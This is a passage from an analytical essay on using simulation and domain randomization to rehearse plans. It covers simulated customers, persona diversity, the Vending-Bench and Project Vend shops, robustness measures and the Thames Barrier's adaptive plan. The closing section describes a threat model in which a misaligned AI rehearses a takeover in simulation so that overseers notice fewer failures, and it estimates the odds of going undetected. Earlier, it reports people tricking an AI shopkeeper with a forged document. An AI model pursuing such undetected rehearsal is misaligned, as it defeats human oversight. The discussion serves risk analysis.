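$$\mathrm{Var}(b)=\mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[b\mid z]\big)+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(b\mid z)\big].$$

The first part measures how much average behaviour differs between descriptions, and the second measures how much behaviour varies across repeated runs of the same description. If the model portrays every manager as polite and has them all install the filter within a month, both parts are small, and adding another million personas won't help.

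### Simulated customers and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated people with real ones on the same tasks. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change records, and has to follow company rules. Normally, a second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, in 165 tasks, and compared these conversations with ones in which 31 language models played the customer with the same agent.

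Three separate groups of participants completed all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how closely one group of people resembles another. Their index of resemblance runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information customers give at a time, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to problems. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds on easier and harder tasks, and the sixth compares customers' ratings of the agent.

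Each behaviour score averages several measurements. If a measurement is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, 49.0% of messages from the model GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, which gives a score of about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index, while groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Some of the differences were large:

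| Measurement | People | A simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifying details per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

A simulated customer asking for help with a return tends to give a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message, while a real customer might give only a first name. When something goes wrong, simulated customers often politely suggest another approach, whereas people complain or make accusations.

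The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with some of the strongest. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the four models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, because their conversations didn't resemble people's more closely than the general-purpose models' did.

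Inflated results do little harm to a comparison if every option gains equally, as with the taxes in the AI Economist, but cooperative simulated customers probably don't help all agents equally. An agent that never asks for missing information loses little when customers volunteer everything, so it could outperform a more careful agent in simulation but do worse than it with real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with real people to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

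Using a language model to judge the results as well adds another source of error. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the customers did, by 55% of the rating scale. The benchmark's automatic check, which tests only whether the database ends up in the expected state, predicted customers' opinions no better. Customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

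Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulator by telling it how real customers behave. Across 50 tasks, some of its behaviors moved closer to people's, but others moved further away, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small first attempt, and better instructions may work. Waiting for more capable models may not be enough, since outside OpenAI's GPT series they were not reliably better at playing customers.

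The study itself is limited because its participants were also playing a part, came from one mostly English-speaking American population, and all talked to the same agent. The index also barely measures how customers differ from one another. If 15.3% of every simulated customer's messages were polite, the simulator would get a perfect score for politeness, even if a few real customers were always polite and many never were. A simulator could therefore reach 92.7 and still leave out the customers most likely to make a plan fail.

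### Randomizing the office instead of the people

Researchers have already applied domain randomization to language-model agents in a form closer to the one used for robots. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out requests by calling software tools, such as a program that looks up the weather. It changed 199 requests in 22 ways, each matching a fault that programmers had reported or researchers had documented. Across 21 models, some changes hurt performance far more than others.

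| What changed | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typing errors in the request, or a reworded tool description | Under 5 percentage points |
| Available tools | A second tool with the same name but the wrong inputs | 10 to 20 points |
| Labels that help the agent choose a tool | A wrong tool whose name suggests that it is fast or cheap | About 40 points |
| Tool responses | The first call times out or returns an error | About 30 points |

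The researchers then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 requests, randomizing the first three kinds of change. They compared it with a model that other researchers had trained by the same method on unaltered requests. The new model scored 46.3% on altered requests, compared with 40.4% for the earlier one, and both scored about 64% on unaltered requests.

The training did not include tool errors, yet the number of failures after an error fell from 808 to 702. The original model often gave up after an error and told the user to try again later, while the model trained with randomization was more likely to make another attempt. Training on misleading labels and duplicate tools had apparently made it more persistent in general.

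Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also measured how much training on some kinds of change helps with another kind. With the original training, the model chose correctly in 18.8% of cases with misleading labels. Training on altered wording and tool lists raised this to 23.0%, and including misleading labels in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Training without misleading labels therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement that came from including them. This modestly supports the hope that randomizing the listed problems also prepares a plan for unlisted ones, at least when they are similar.

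All 22 changes leave people's aims the same. A typing error, for example, alters only how somebody asks for something. In every altered request, the user is honest, has one fixed goal, and would be satisfied by the same correct tool call as before. The changes are comparable to misfiled forms and broken telephones, which are common in a ministry. A plan should survive such faults, but the filter rule is more likely to fail because a manager doesn't want to run the filter.

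### Too many average people

If language models are to supply the human aims, their simulated people have to differ from one another about as much as real people do. Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate societies, markets or games. Fourteen compared the results with human data, and all of these checked whether average behaviour matched. Only nine checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation than among real people.

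Wu, Peng and colleagues trace this to training. A language model learns to predict text, which rewards common ways of thinking and speaking more than rare ones. They describe the result as an "average persona". In one experiment, players tried to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses. GPT-4's most frequent guesses matched people's, but it rarely made the less common guesses that people also made.

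Telling the model much more about a person does not solve the problem. Digital twins are simulated copies of particular people, built from detailed information about each one. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a project covering 19 studies found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the twins' answers and those of their human originals, so the twins account for about 4% of the differences between people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports, from what appears to be the same project, that twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of 164 measured outcomes.

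*Distribution-First Population Simulation* also cites a finding that 68 to 83% of effects that were absent in people became statistically significant in synthetic data. A narrow spread of simulated answers could help explain this, because small differences between groups are easier to detect when answers within each group vary little. A planner who simulates factory owners' responses to two letters might therefore find that one letter clearly works better, even though real owners would respond to both in the same way.

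The spread can also determine whether a plan works at all. Wu, Peng and colleagues cite the threshold models of the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in which people join in once enough others have done so. Suppose each of the 1,000 factories stops running its filter once a certain number of others have stopped, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999. The factory with threshold 0 stops first, then the one with threshold 1, and so on until all have stopped and the rule removes nothing. If a simulator gets the average threshold right, at about 500, but gives it to every manager, nobody in the simulation stops and the rule removes the full 8,000 tonnes.

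Some questions don't need this much variety. Thomas Schelling's model produces segregated neighbourhoods even when everyone has identical preferences, and simulations with language models have reproduced the result. But planners would need to know in advance that their question is one of these.

### Measuring who is missing

A simulator can match the average answer to every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of real managers trust the inspectors and would report a broken filter, while the other half would do neither. A simulator could match both averages by making half its managers trust the inspectors but hide a broken filter, and the other half distrust them but report it, even though no real manager fits either description.

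Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that detects this. They had language models answer 100 survey questions as people of a given age, sex, income and so on. For each real respondent, they found the simulated one whose complete set of answers was closest. They then took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a simulated counterpart, and divided it by the same distance between real respondents:

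$$\text{coverage gap}=\frac{d^{95}(\text{real}\to\text{simulated})}{d^{95}(\text{real}\to\text{other real})}.$$

A value of 1 means the simulated group covers real people as well as another sample of real people would. Higher values mean some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
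| A statistical model of the answers and the links between pairs of them | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately, at its real frequency | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with the frequency of each answer corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

The language models did worse than a procedure that combines unrelated answers. The comparison gives the statistical methods an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents used in the test. But a gap remained even after the correction gave the language models the real answer frequencies too.

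Some models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, produced mostly typical people and left out unusual ones. On the election survey, others, such as GPT-5.4-nano, produced people unlike any real respondent. This second fault may be less serious for training, since driving policies still learned well from simulated drivers who crashed far too often. Leaving people out does more harm, because training can't prepare a plan for kinds of people who are absent from the simulation.

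The usual way to reach rare cases is to draw more samples. When Kumagae and Kaneko increased the simulated group from 100 to 10,000 people, the gap for three models fell from 1.20–1.27 to 1.09–1.13. If the trend continued, reaching 1 would take roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, but it was already slowing. Making the models' word choices more random changed the gap by at most 0.033. Larger models and longer reasoning mostly helped a little, but no setting matched the simple statistical model in the second row.

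These are survey answers from one country, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. Kumagae and Kaneko also used ordinary prompts and did not test the more elaborate methods for producing variety.

### Personas for the rare cases

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed one of those methods in *Persona Generators* (2026). They argue that a simulated population for testing should cover the whole range of possible people, including rare ones, instead of matching how common each type is. Domain randomization rests on the same reasoning. A planner who has the whole range can still give more weight to the common types afterwards.

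Their generator is a program that takes a short description of a situation and a few dimensions along which people might differ. It first sets each person's position on every dimension, then has a language model write a full description of that person. Setting the positions first stops the language model from drifting towards typical people.

Paglieri and colleagues developed the final program from three simple versions using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. Each candidate program created 25 simulated people for each questionnaire it was tested on, and it scored higher if their answers were spread widely, with few large gaps. After 500 rounds, the best programs also produced more varied people than the alternatives on questionnaires that were not used during the search.

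One study gave a standard personality test to 100 simulated people from each method and compared their answers with those of 1,000 real people.

| Method | Share of the human range covered |
|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 62.9% |
| Instructions for diversity written by a language model | 54.1% |
| Personas based on US population statistics | 51.5% |
| A name and nothing else | 28.1% |

About 98% of the evolved personas also stayed within the range of real answers, so the extra variety was mostly realistic. In conversations set after a distracted driver had damaged their car, personas from the other methods were polite and keen to cooperate, while some of the evolved ones were openly angry.

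This is progress on the problem that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found with customers, but the best method still missed more than a third of the human range. It also varies people along dimensions that somebody has listed, typically two or three per questionnaire. For the filter rule, a planner might choose trust in government and concern about cost. The generator would then produce managers with every combination of the two, but nothing would specifically lead it to produce one who starts a filter rental business.

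### The case for simulated people

Language models often predict the average response better than the variation among responses. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that language models can predict the results of social science experiments, which mostly means predicting how much a message or a change in wording moves the average answer. A planner could use such predictions to choose between two letters to factory owners, but would learn much less from them about the one owner in a hundred who takes the letter to court.

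The spread of simulated responses may be useful even when it is too narrow. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models understate how much people's well-being varies, but that the variation they produce rises and falls across the income distribution in broadly the same places as in real data. If simulated managers' delays vary half as much as real ones, a planner with some real records could widen the spread of the simulated delays to match. This works for quantities such as days or dollars, but it can't add kinds of behavior that the simulation never produced, such as bribery.

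Training can also make the simulators behave more like people. According to Li and colleagues, UserLM was trained on 384,000 human conversations to write the user's turns instead of the assistant's, but its 8-billion-parameter version scored only 62.0 on Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses written criticism instead. The model plays its part, a second language model explains what was unconvincing, and the first tries again with this advice. Training then reinforces the better attempts, so that the model eventually does well without advice.

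The average score of their small model across ten benchmarks rose from 0.533 to 0.726, above the 0.663 of the much larger GPT-5.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.678, so the written criticism accounts for only part of the gain. Most of these benchmarks reward a correct answer or a convincing performance, so a model could score well even if all the managers it simulated made the same decision.

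Training an assistant with simulated users has helped real users in at least one case. *CollabLLM* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, trained an assistant in simulated conversations to choose replies that help later in the conversation, such as a question that prevents a misunderstanding. In a test with 201 people, the assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. As in the cooking game, both sides had the same goal, so simulated users didn't need hidden motives to be useful for training.

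### A simulated shop and a real one

AI systems have rarely been given the same kind of organization to run in both simulation and reality, but a small shop is one example. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The model chose products and prices and emailed suppliers, whose replies another language model wrote. Customers never spoke, and a formula calculated sales from the price, season, weather, day of the week and product variety. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

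Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Much of what happened had no counterpart in the simulator's sales formula:

| Event in the real shop | What a simulator would have needed |
|---|---|
| An employee asked for a tungsten cube, others joined in, and the shop sold metal cubes at a loss | Customers who suggest products, partly for fun |
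| Employees talked the shop into discounts and free items | Customers who bargain and compare notes |
| The shop charged $3 for a drink that was free in a nearby staff fridge | A competitor with a price of zero |
| The shop told customers to pay into an account it had made up | Payments that can go astray |

The comparison is loose because the models differed and employees of an AI company have unusual reasons to tease an AI running a shop. Some of the failures were also mistakes that a better model might avoid in any shop.

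The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, supports that last point. With newer models, better record-keeping tools and a second AI system as chief executive, the shop mostly stopped losing money. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock and used a forged board document to suspend the AI chief executive's authority. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

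Designers can add such events once they know about them. A later version of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, includes suppliers who try to overcharge, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Other events are harder to anticipate. During the second phase, an Anthropic employee proposed a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, and the AI managers were keen until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

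## Robust plans, adaptive plans and mistakes that cannot be undone

According to the argument by analogy, a plan that performs well across the simulated worlds should also perform well in reality. People often call such a plan robust. But different ways of measuring performance across many worlds can favour different plans.

### Three plans in four worlds

Suppose the government has three plans for reducing pollution. Plan A orders every factory to fit a filter this year. Plan B only replaces old boilers in government buildings. Plan C introduces the filter rule in stages. In world 1 the industry complies willingly, and in world 2 it complies but complains. In world 3 an election halts the later stages of plan C. In world 4 the courts strike down the rule, and the government has to compensate the factories. The figures are invented and show net benefits in millions.

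| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict rule | 12 | 12 | 12 | −16 | 5 | −16 | 19 |
| B, government boilers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| C, rule in stages | 7 | 7 | 5 | −2 | 4.25 | −2 | 7 |

In world 4 the best plan is B, which earns 3, so plan A falls 19 short of it, and this shortfall is its regret. If $V_w(\pi)$ is the result of plan $\pi$ in world $w$ and $q_w$ is that world's weight, the three measures are:

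$$\text{best average: }\max_{\pi}\sum_{w}q_w V_w(\pi)$$

$$\text{best worst case: }\max_{\pi}\min_{w}V_w(\pi)$$

$$\text{smallest maximum regret: }\min_{\pi}\max_{w}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_w(\pi')-V_w(\pi)\Big]$$

With equal weights, plan A has the best average, plan B has the best worst case, and plan C has the smallest maximum regret. Anyone who favours one of these plans can therefore call it the robust choice.

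Domain randomization uses a plan's average result, but the argument's conclusion is about regret, which is how much worse the plan does than the best plan for the real world. The best result available in each world does not depend on which plan the government picks, so the plan with the highest average result also has the lowest average regret. Plan A's average regret is 4.75, but all of it comes from world 4, where its regret is 19. Chen and colleagues have to allow for this kind of concentrated loss in their proof.

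Planners can also count the worlds in which a plan meets a standard, as Hadjimichael and colleagues did for water users. If the standard is a benefit of at least 5, plans A and C meet it in three of the four worlds and plan B in none. If the standard is only to avoid a loss, plan B meets it in all four worlds and plans A and C in three.

### Where the weights come from

Which plan has the best average depends on the weight $p$ given to world 4. If the other three worlds share the remaining weight equally, the averages are $12-28p$ for plan A, 3 for plan B, and about $6.33-8.33p$ for plan C. Plan A is best until $p$ reaches about 0.29, plan C from there to 0.40, and plan B above that. A planner who puts the chance of defeat in court at 25% should choose A, and one who puts it at 35% should choose C, but it would be hard to justify either estimate over the other.

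Roboticists can base many of their probabilities on measurements, for example by weighing a hundred cubes. A government may have only two or three similar earlier rules to go on, and different judges considered those under different laws. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) notes that under deep uncertainty, people can list plausible possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood. In the filter example, the ministry and the industry association would probably give different values for $p$, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

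Giving every world equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the planner divides the possibilities into worlds. Each plan earns the same in world 1 as in world 2. If the planner merges these two worlds into one called "the industry complies", three worlds remain, each with a weight of one third. The averages become 2.67 for plan A, 3 for plan B and 3.33 for plan C. The best plan is now C instead of A, although the planner has learned nothing new about the industry or the courts.

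Merging the two worlds doesn't affect the worst case or the largest regret, but adding a plan that the government would never choose can change which plan has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose somebody proposes plan D, which earns 10 in world 4 and nothing in the others. D isn't the best plan on any of the three measures, but it raises the best result available in world 4 from 3 to 10, so the largest regret of plan C rises from 7 to 12. The largest regret of plan B is still 9, so B replaces C as the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

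### How often the measures disagree

McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures of robustness by applying them to plans from earlier studies. They used 72 plans for extending the water supply of Adelaide, Australia, across 125 scenarios; 19 rules for releasing water from Lake Como, Italy, across 28 climate scenarios; and 11 flood plans for the Waas, an imaginary river based on a branch of the Rhine, across 3,000 scenarios. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the pair in the same order.

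| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |

For Lake Como and the Waas, all three measures would usually have led to the same advice. In Adelaide, the worst-case measure was the exception. Under many of the plans, the worst scenario left the city short of water in every year, so those plans scored equally on this measure, and a planner using it alone couldn't choose between them.

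Some other measures disagreed far more. One, which describes how tightly a plan's results cluster, agreed with the average on only 9% of pairs in Adelaide. McPhail and colleagues explain that measures tend to agree when they combine the results in similar ways, or when one plan beats the other in most scenarios. Some earlier comparisons they cite found that the choice of measure made little difference, while others found that it changed the decision.

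Calculating several measures takes little extra work once the simulations have run. If the measures favour the same plan, the planner doesn't need to settle which measure is right. But I would not expect them to agree on social plans as often as they did on these water plans. A reservoir rule that copes with one dry scenario probably copes with others, whereas a regulation can work well in most worlds and fail completely in one where a court strikes it down. In the table of three plans, ranking by the average reverses the ranking by the worst case.

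### The cost of wide ranges

Planners who doubt their ranges can widen them, but this has a drawback even when the real value lies inside the range. Suppose the ministry must order replacement filters a year in advance. Each unused filter costs 1, and each missing filter costs 4 because a factory pollutes while it waits. If every number of filters in the range is equally likely to be needed, the order with the lowest average cost is four fifths of the way up the range.

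| Range for the number needed | Best order | Cost if factories need 100 | Cost if factories need 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 106 | 6 | 296 |
| 0 to 200 | 160 | 60 | 80 |

The wide range works like insurance. It costs 54 more if the factories need 100 filters and saves 216 if they need 180. If those are the only two possibilities, the wide range is worth choosing when the chance of needing 180 is more than 20%. So a planner who uses it still needs a rough idea of how likely the extreme case is.

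The same trade-off exists in robotics. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lecture notes written with substantial help from GPT, warns that a control policy trained on widely different dynamics may move cautiously even on a robot that behaves normally, which makes it slower and less precise. Randomizing implausible combinations of parameters can also teach it the wrong behavior. Lee recommends measuring the important parameters as accurately as is practical, randomizing only the uncertainty that remains, and testing the policy under both normal and unfamiliar conditions. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the Rubik's cube hand, which trained more slowly when the fixed ranges were wider.

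A ministry often can't follow the first part of Lee's advice before a rule takes effect, so it has to keep wide ranges and accept a more cautious plan. The cautious Plan B never loses money, but in worlds 1, 2 and 3 it gives up a benefit of 9, and the people who live near the factories keep breathing the pollution.

### How quickly a plan can learn

Planners could avoid much of this drawback if the recovery premise holds. If they can learn which world they are in as the plan proceeds and repair early mistakes, the plan doesn't need to suit every world from the start. The robot hand got useful feedback within seconds and the shop in Anthropic's office within a month, and both could try again after a failure.

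A government may wait much longer for useful feedback. Suppose the ministry judges the filter rule by pollution readings in a nearby town. The factories cause a fifth of the pollution there, and the weather makes monthly readings vary by about 20%. A working filter removes 80% of a factory's emissions, so the average reading would be only 6.4% lower with 90% compliance than with 50%. To tell these two worlds apart, the ministry might want the difference to be twice the standard error of its average reading. The number of months it needs is then

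$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 20}{6.4}\right)^2\approx 39.$$

In a four-year term, that leaves nine months to act on the answer. With sensors in the chimneys, planners could have an answer within days, so the speed of feedback depends partly on what they choose to measure. But some goals inherently take years to reach. If a reform of primary schools is meant to raise adult earnings, its main result won't appear for fifteen years or more.

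Planners can speed up learning with a probe, a small action taken mainly to gain information. For example, the ministry could apply the rule to 100 factories for a year before extending it to the other 900. The delay leaves about 5,000 tonnes of pollution in the air if 70% of those 900 would have complied, but if the rule would have failed, the delay does very little harm and saves the government from a larger mistake.

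A probe can also change the situation it is meant to reveal. During the trial year, the industry association can study the rule, hire lawyers and look for a sympathetic court, so compliance during the trial may be a poor guide to compliance afterwards. Similarly, if a company asks its staff whether they would accept a move to another city, some will start looking for new jobs before it has decided anything. The guarantee for domain randomization requires that the planner be able to return to the starting point, which is impossible in both cases.

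Some failures end the attempt. Suppose each probe of a controversial reform has a 5% chance of bringing down the government that supports it. The chance of surviving ten probes is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If the planner needs ten probes to identify the right version of the reform, there is about a 40% chance that the government will fall before it can introduce that version. A simulator starts a new episode after each failure, so a policy can learn from thousands of failures. Training can still teach the policy to avoid them, but only if the episode ends when the government falls and the score reflects everything lost afterwards.

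### Paying to find out first

In the table of plans, the strict rule is excellent unless the courts strike it down. Suppose the government can first apply the rule to a single factory and let the industry challenge it in court. The test case carries a penalty of 2, mostly from delay, and shows whether the full rule would survive. The government then chooses plan A if the rule survives and plan B if it doesn't.

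| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test case, then A or B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7.75 | 1 | 2 |

This adaptive plan has a better average and a smaller maximum regret than any of the three fixed plans. Only the worst case still favours plan B, by 3 to 1. The most that the government should pay for the information, if it cares about the average, is the difference between choosing after it knows the world and choosing before:

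$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{\pi}V_w(\pi)\Big]-\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_w\big[V_w(\pi)\big]=9.75-5=4.75.$$

The test case has to be reliable, though. If it gives the wrong answer one time in five, the average falls from 7.75 to 5.45, barely above the 5 that plan A yields without any test.

In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the classic argument for keeping options open. They considered whether a government should develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. A government that preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but it can't undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that the possibility of learning more gives preservation an extra value, even for a government that isn't averse to risk. Comparing the two options' expected benefits leaves this value out if the comparison assumes that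 the government must make the whole decision today.

The test case relies on the same reasoning. Once the factories have bought their filters, the government can't avoid paying compensation in world 4. If it could repeal the rule for free, it would have little reason to wait, because it could introduce plan A and see what happened. Randomized rehearsal can capture the value of waiting only if the simulator allows for waiting and produces the information that would arrive in the meantime.

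Waiting does not always keep options open. Another year of pollution causes some permanent illnesses, and during the delay a company may build a factory that will run for forty years. Planners therefore have to compare the losses from acting too early with the losses from acting too late.

### Signposts and triggers

A plan can also prepare for several changes of course. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues combined earlier work on adaptive planning into a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners first identify the conditions under which each possible action would stop meeting their goals. They then map sequences of actions, called pathways, so that another action is ready when one stops being enough. They monitor signposts, such as sea level or the share of factories that comply, and take the next step when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger.

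The trigger must come early enough to leave time to act. If a flood barrier takes 20 years to build and the city will need it in 2070, planners must decide by 2050. They can't wait until the old defences fail, so they still need a forecast that is reasonably accurate 20 years ahead. This is easier than forecasting the whole century, but an adaptive plan still depends on coverage and fidelity over that shorter period.

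Triggers can also go off by mistake. Suppose the ministry inspects 100 of the 1,000 factories at random each year and installs chimney sensors if fewer than 60 are running their filters. True compliance is 65%, so the sensors are unnecessary. Chance alone would still set off the trigger in about one year out of nine, and the probability of at least one false alarm in four years would be nearly 40%. Lowering the threshold to 50 would prevent nearly all of these false alarms, but the ministry would respond later to a real collapse in compliance. Simulation is well suited to comparing such thresholds before the ministry chooses one.

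Simulation can't easily show whether people will respond to the trigger itself. If the industry association knows that 60 is the critical number, it has a reason to keep inspection results just above 60. A later government may also ignore the trigger because the next step is expensive or unpopular. Both are failures of independence, and to simulate them the planner would need rules for how the association and the future government respond.

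### The Thames Barrier

The Thames Barrier is a set of movable gates across the river in east London that protects the city from storm tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, says in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* that engineers designed the existing defences in the 20th century for the water levels they expected then. In 2012 the agency and its partners published Thames Estuary 2100, an adaptive plan for the rest of this century.

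The agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of people at risk and public attitudes. Staff check them every five years and revise the plan every ten. The plan specifies how high the walls must be at each stage. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency keeps those heights but brings the dates forward. It can also switch to another pathway if the change is large enough.

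One of the limits is an average of 50 Barrier closures a year. More closures would leave too little time for maintenance, so the gates might become unreliable. The agency closes the Barrier when a high tide threatens to overtop the walls upstream, so raising those walls reduces the number of closures.

By 2021 the Barrier was almost 40 years old and approaching its 200th closure, an average of about five a year. If the agency waited for the observed average to reach 50, it would have no time left to raise the walls, so it uses projections. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates many possible combinations of sea level, tides, storm surges and river flow to estimate the minimum, average and maximum number of future closures. Randomized simulation therefore helps the agency decide when to act within its adaptive plan.

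The ten-year review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but they vary so much naturally that the agency couldn't tell whether the change was lasting. The human indicators were harder to maintain. The agency cancelled its survey of public attitudes because of the pandemic, although it did survey organizations in the estuary.

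The agency moved some of the main dates in 2023 and describes the changes in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new Barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

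The Environment Agency attributes the earlier milestones to accelerating sea level rise. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, upgrading the existing Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the agency recalculated the costs and benefits, it found much smaller differences between the options, so it decided to keep all the alternatives available until 2040.

The agency also made some corrections that had nothing to do with the sea. It now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream upgrades, instead of five, because it had misjudged how long organizations need to prepare. Work for the 2040 deadline must therefore start five to ten years earlier than the original plan assumed. The agency also cut its estimate of how much tidal habitat the estuary would lose from 1,200 hectares to 598.

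Even these dates may be too late. In August 2026, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) reported a *Financial Times* story that London would need a new barrier 20 years early. Another Russian summary, 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, gives a replacement date between 2050 and 2060. It cites unnamed officials who said that frequent closures had worn out the Barrier and disrupted its maintenance, and adds that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. These accounts are second-hand, so the figures are uncertain. But the 2023 plan allows 30 years from choosing a new barrier to operating it. If the work needs that long, a barrier for 2050 required a decision in 2020, and one for 2060 requires a decision by 2030.

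The agency monitors the estuary and changes its deadlines when the evidence changes, which many plans fail to do. It is not yet clear whether a government will pay for a new barrier in time. The Thames is also a favourable case, because sea level is easy to measure, changes slowly and doesn't respond to the plan. A minister who wants to reform a tax has less time and less reliable signposts, and opponents can see the triggers and respond to them.

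### What the simulator still has to do

Adaptive plans are the best reply to the objection that nobody can list or measure everything in advance. They partly extend randomized rehearsal. The 11 flood plans for the Waas were adaptive pathways that researchers developed with the help of simulation, and the robot hand also adjusted to what it observed.

But the 2023 changes to the Thames plan went beyond any rule its designers could have rehearsed in 2012, because the changes drew on climate projections published in 2018, complaints from partner organizations and a reassessment of the costs. The robot hand could adjust its movements, but it had no way to detect that its designers had left out an important option. Revisions like these require years of real observation and officials willing to act on it, whereas domain randomization was appealing because a policy could succeed in reality without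 any such experience.

The simulator can still help planners decide what to observe. In the filter example, it could show that chimney sensors would reveal cheating that inspection certificates miss. The ministry could then install the sensors before the rule takes effect.

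## The dispute over AI systems rehearsing plans in simulation

So far the planners have been people, but an AI system could also rehearse a plan in simulation. Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve, could one day take control away from humans. If such a system had to learn how society works by acting in it, its early attempts might fail visibly, and people could then restrict it or shut it down. Rehearsing well enough in simulation might let it avoid those visible failures.

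Suppose a system fails $k$ times before it succeeds, and people have a chance $d$ of noticing each failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that nobody notices any of them is $(1-d)^k$.

| Chance of noticing each failure | Nobody notices any of 2 failures | Nobody notices any of 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 82% |
| 20% | 64% | 11% |

Good rehearsal would reduce the number of failures, and the dispute is mostly about how much. But the result depends just as much on how noticeable the failures are.

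### The case for rehearsal

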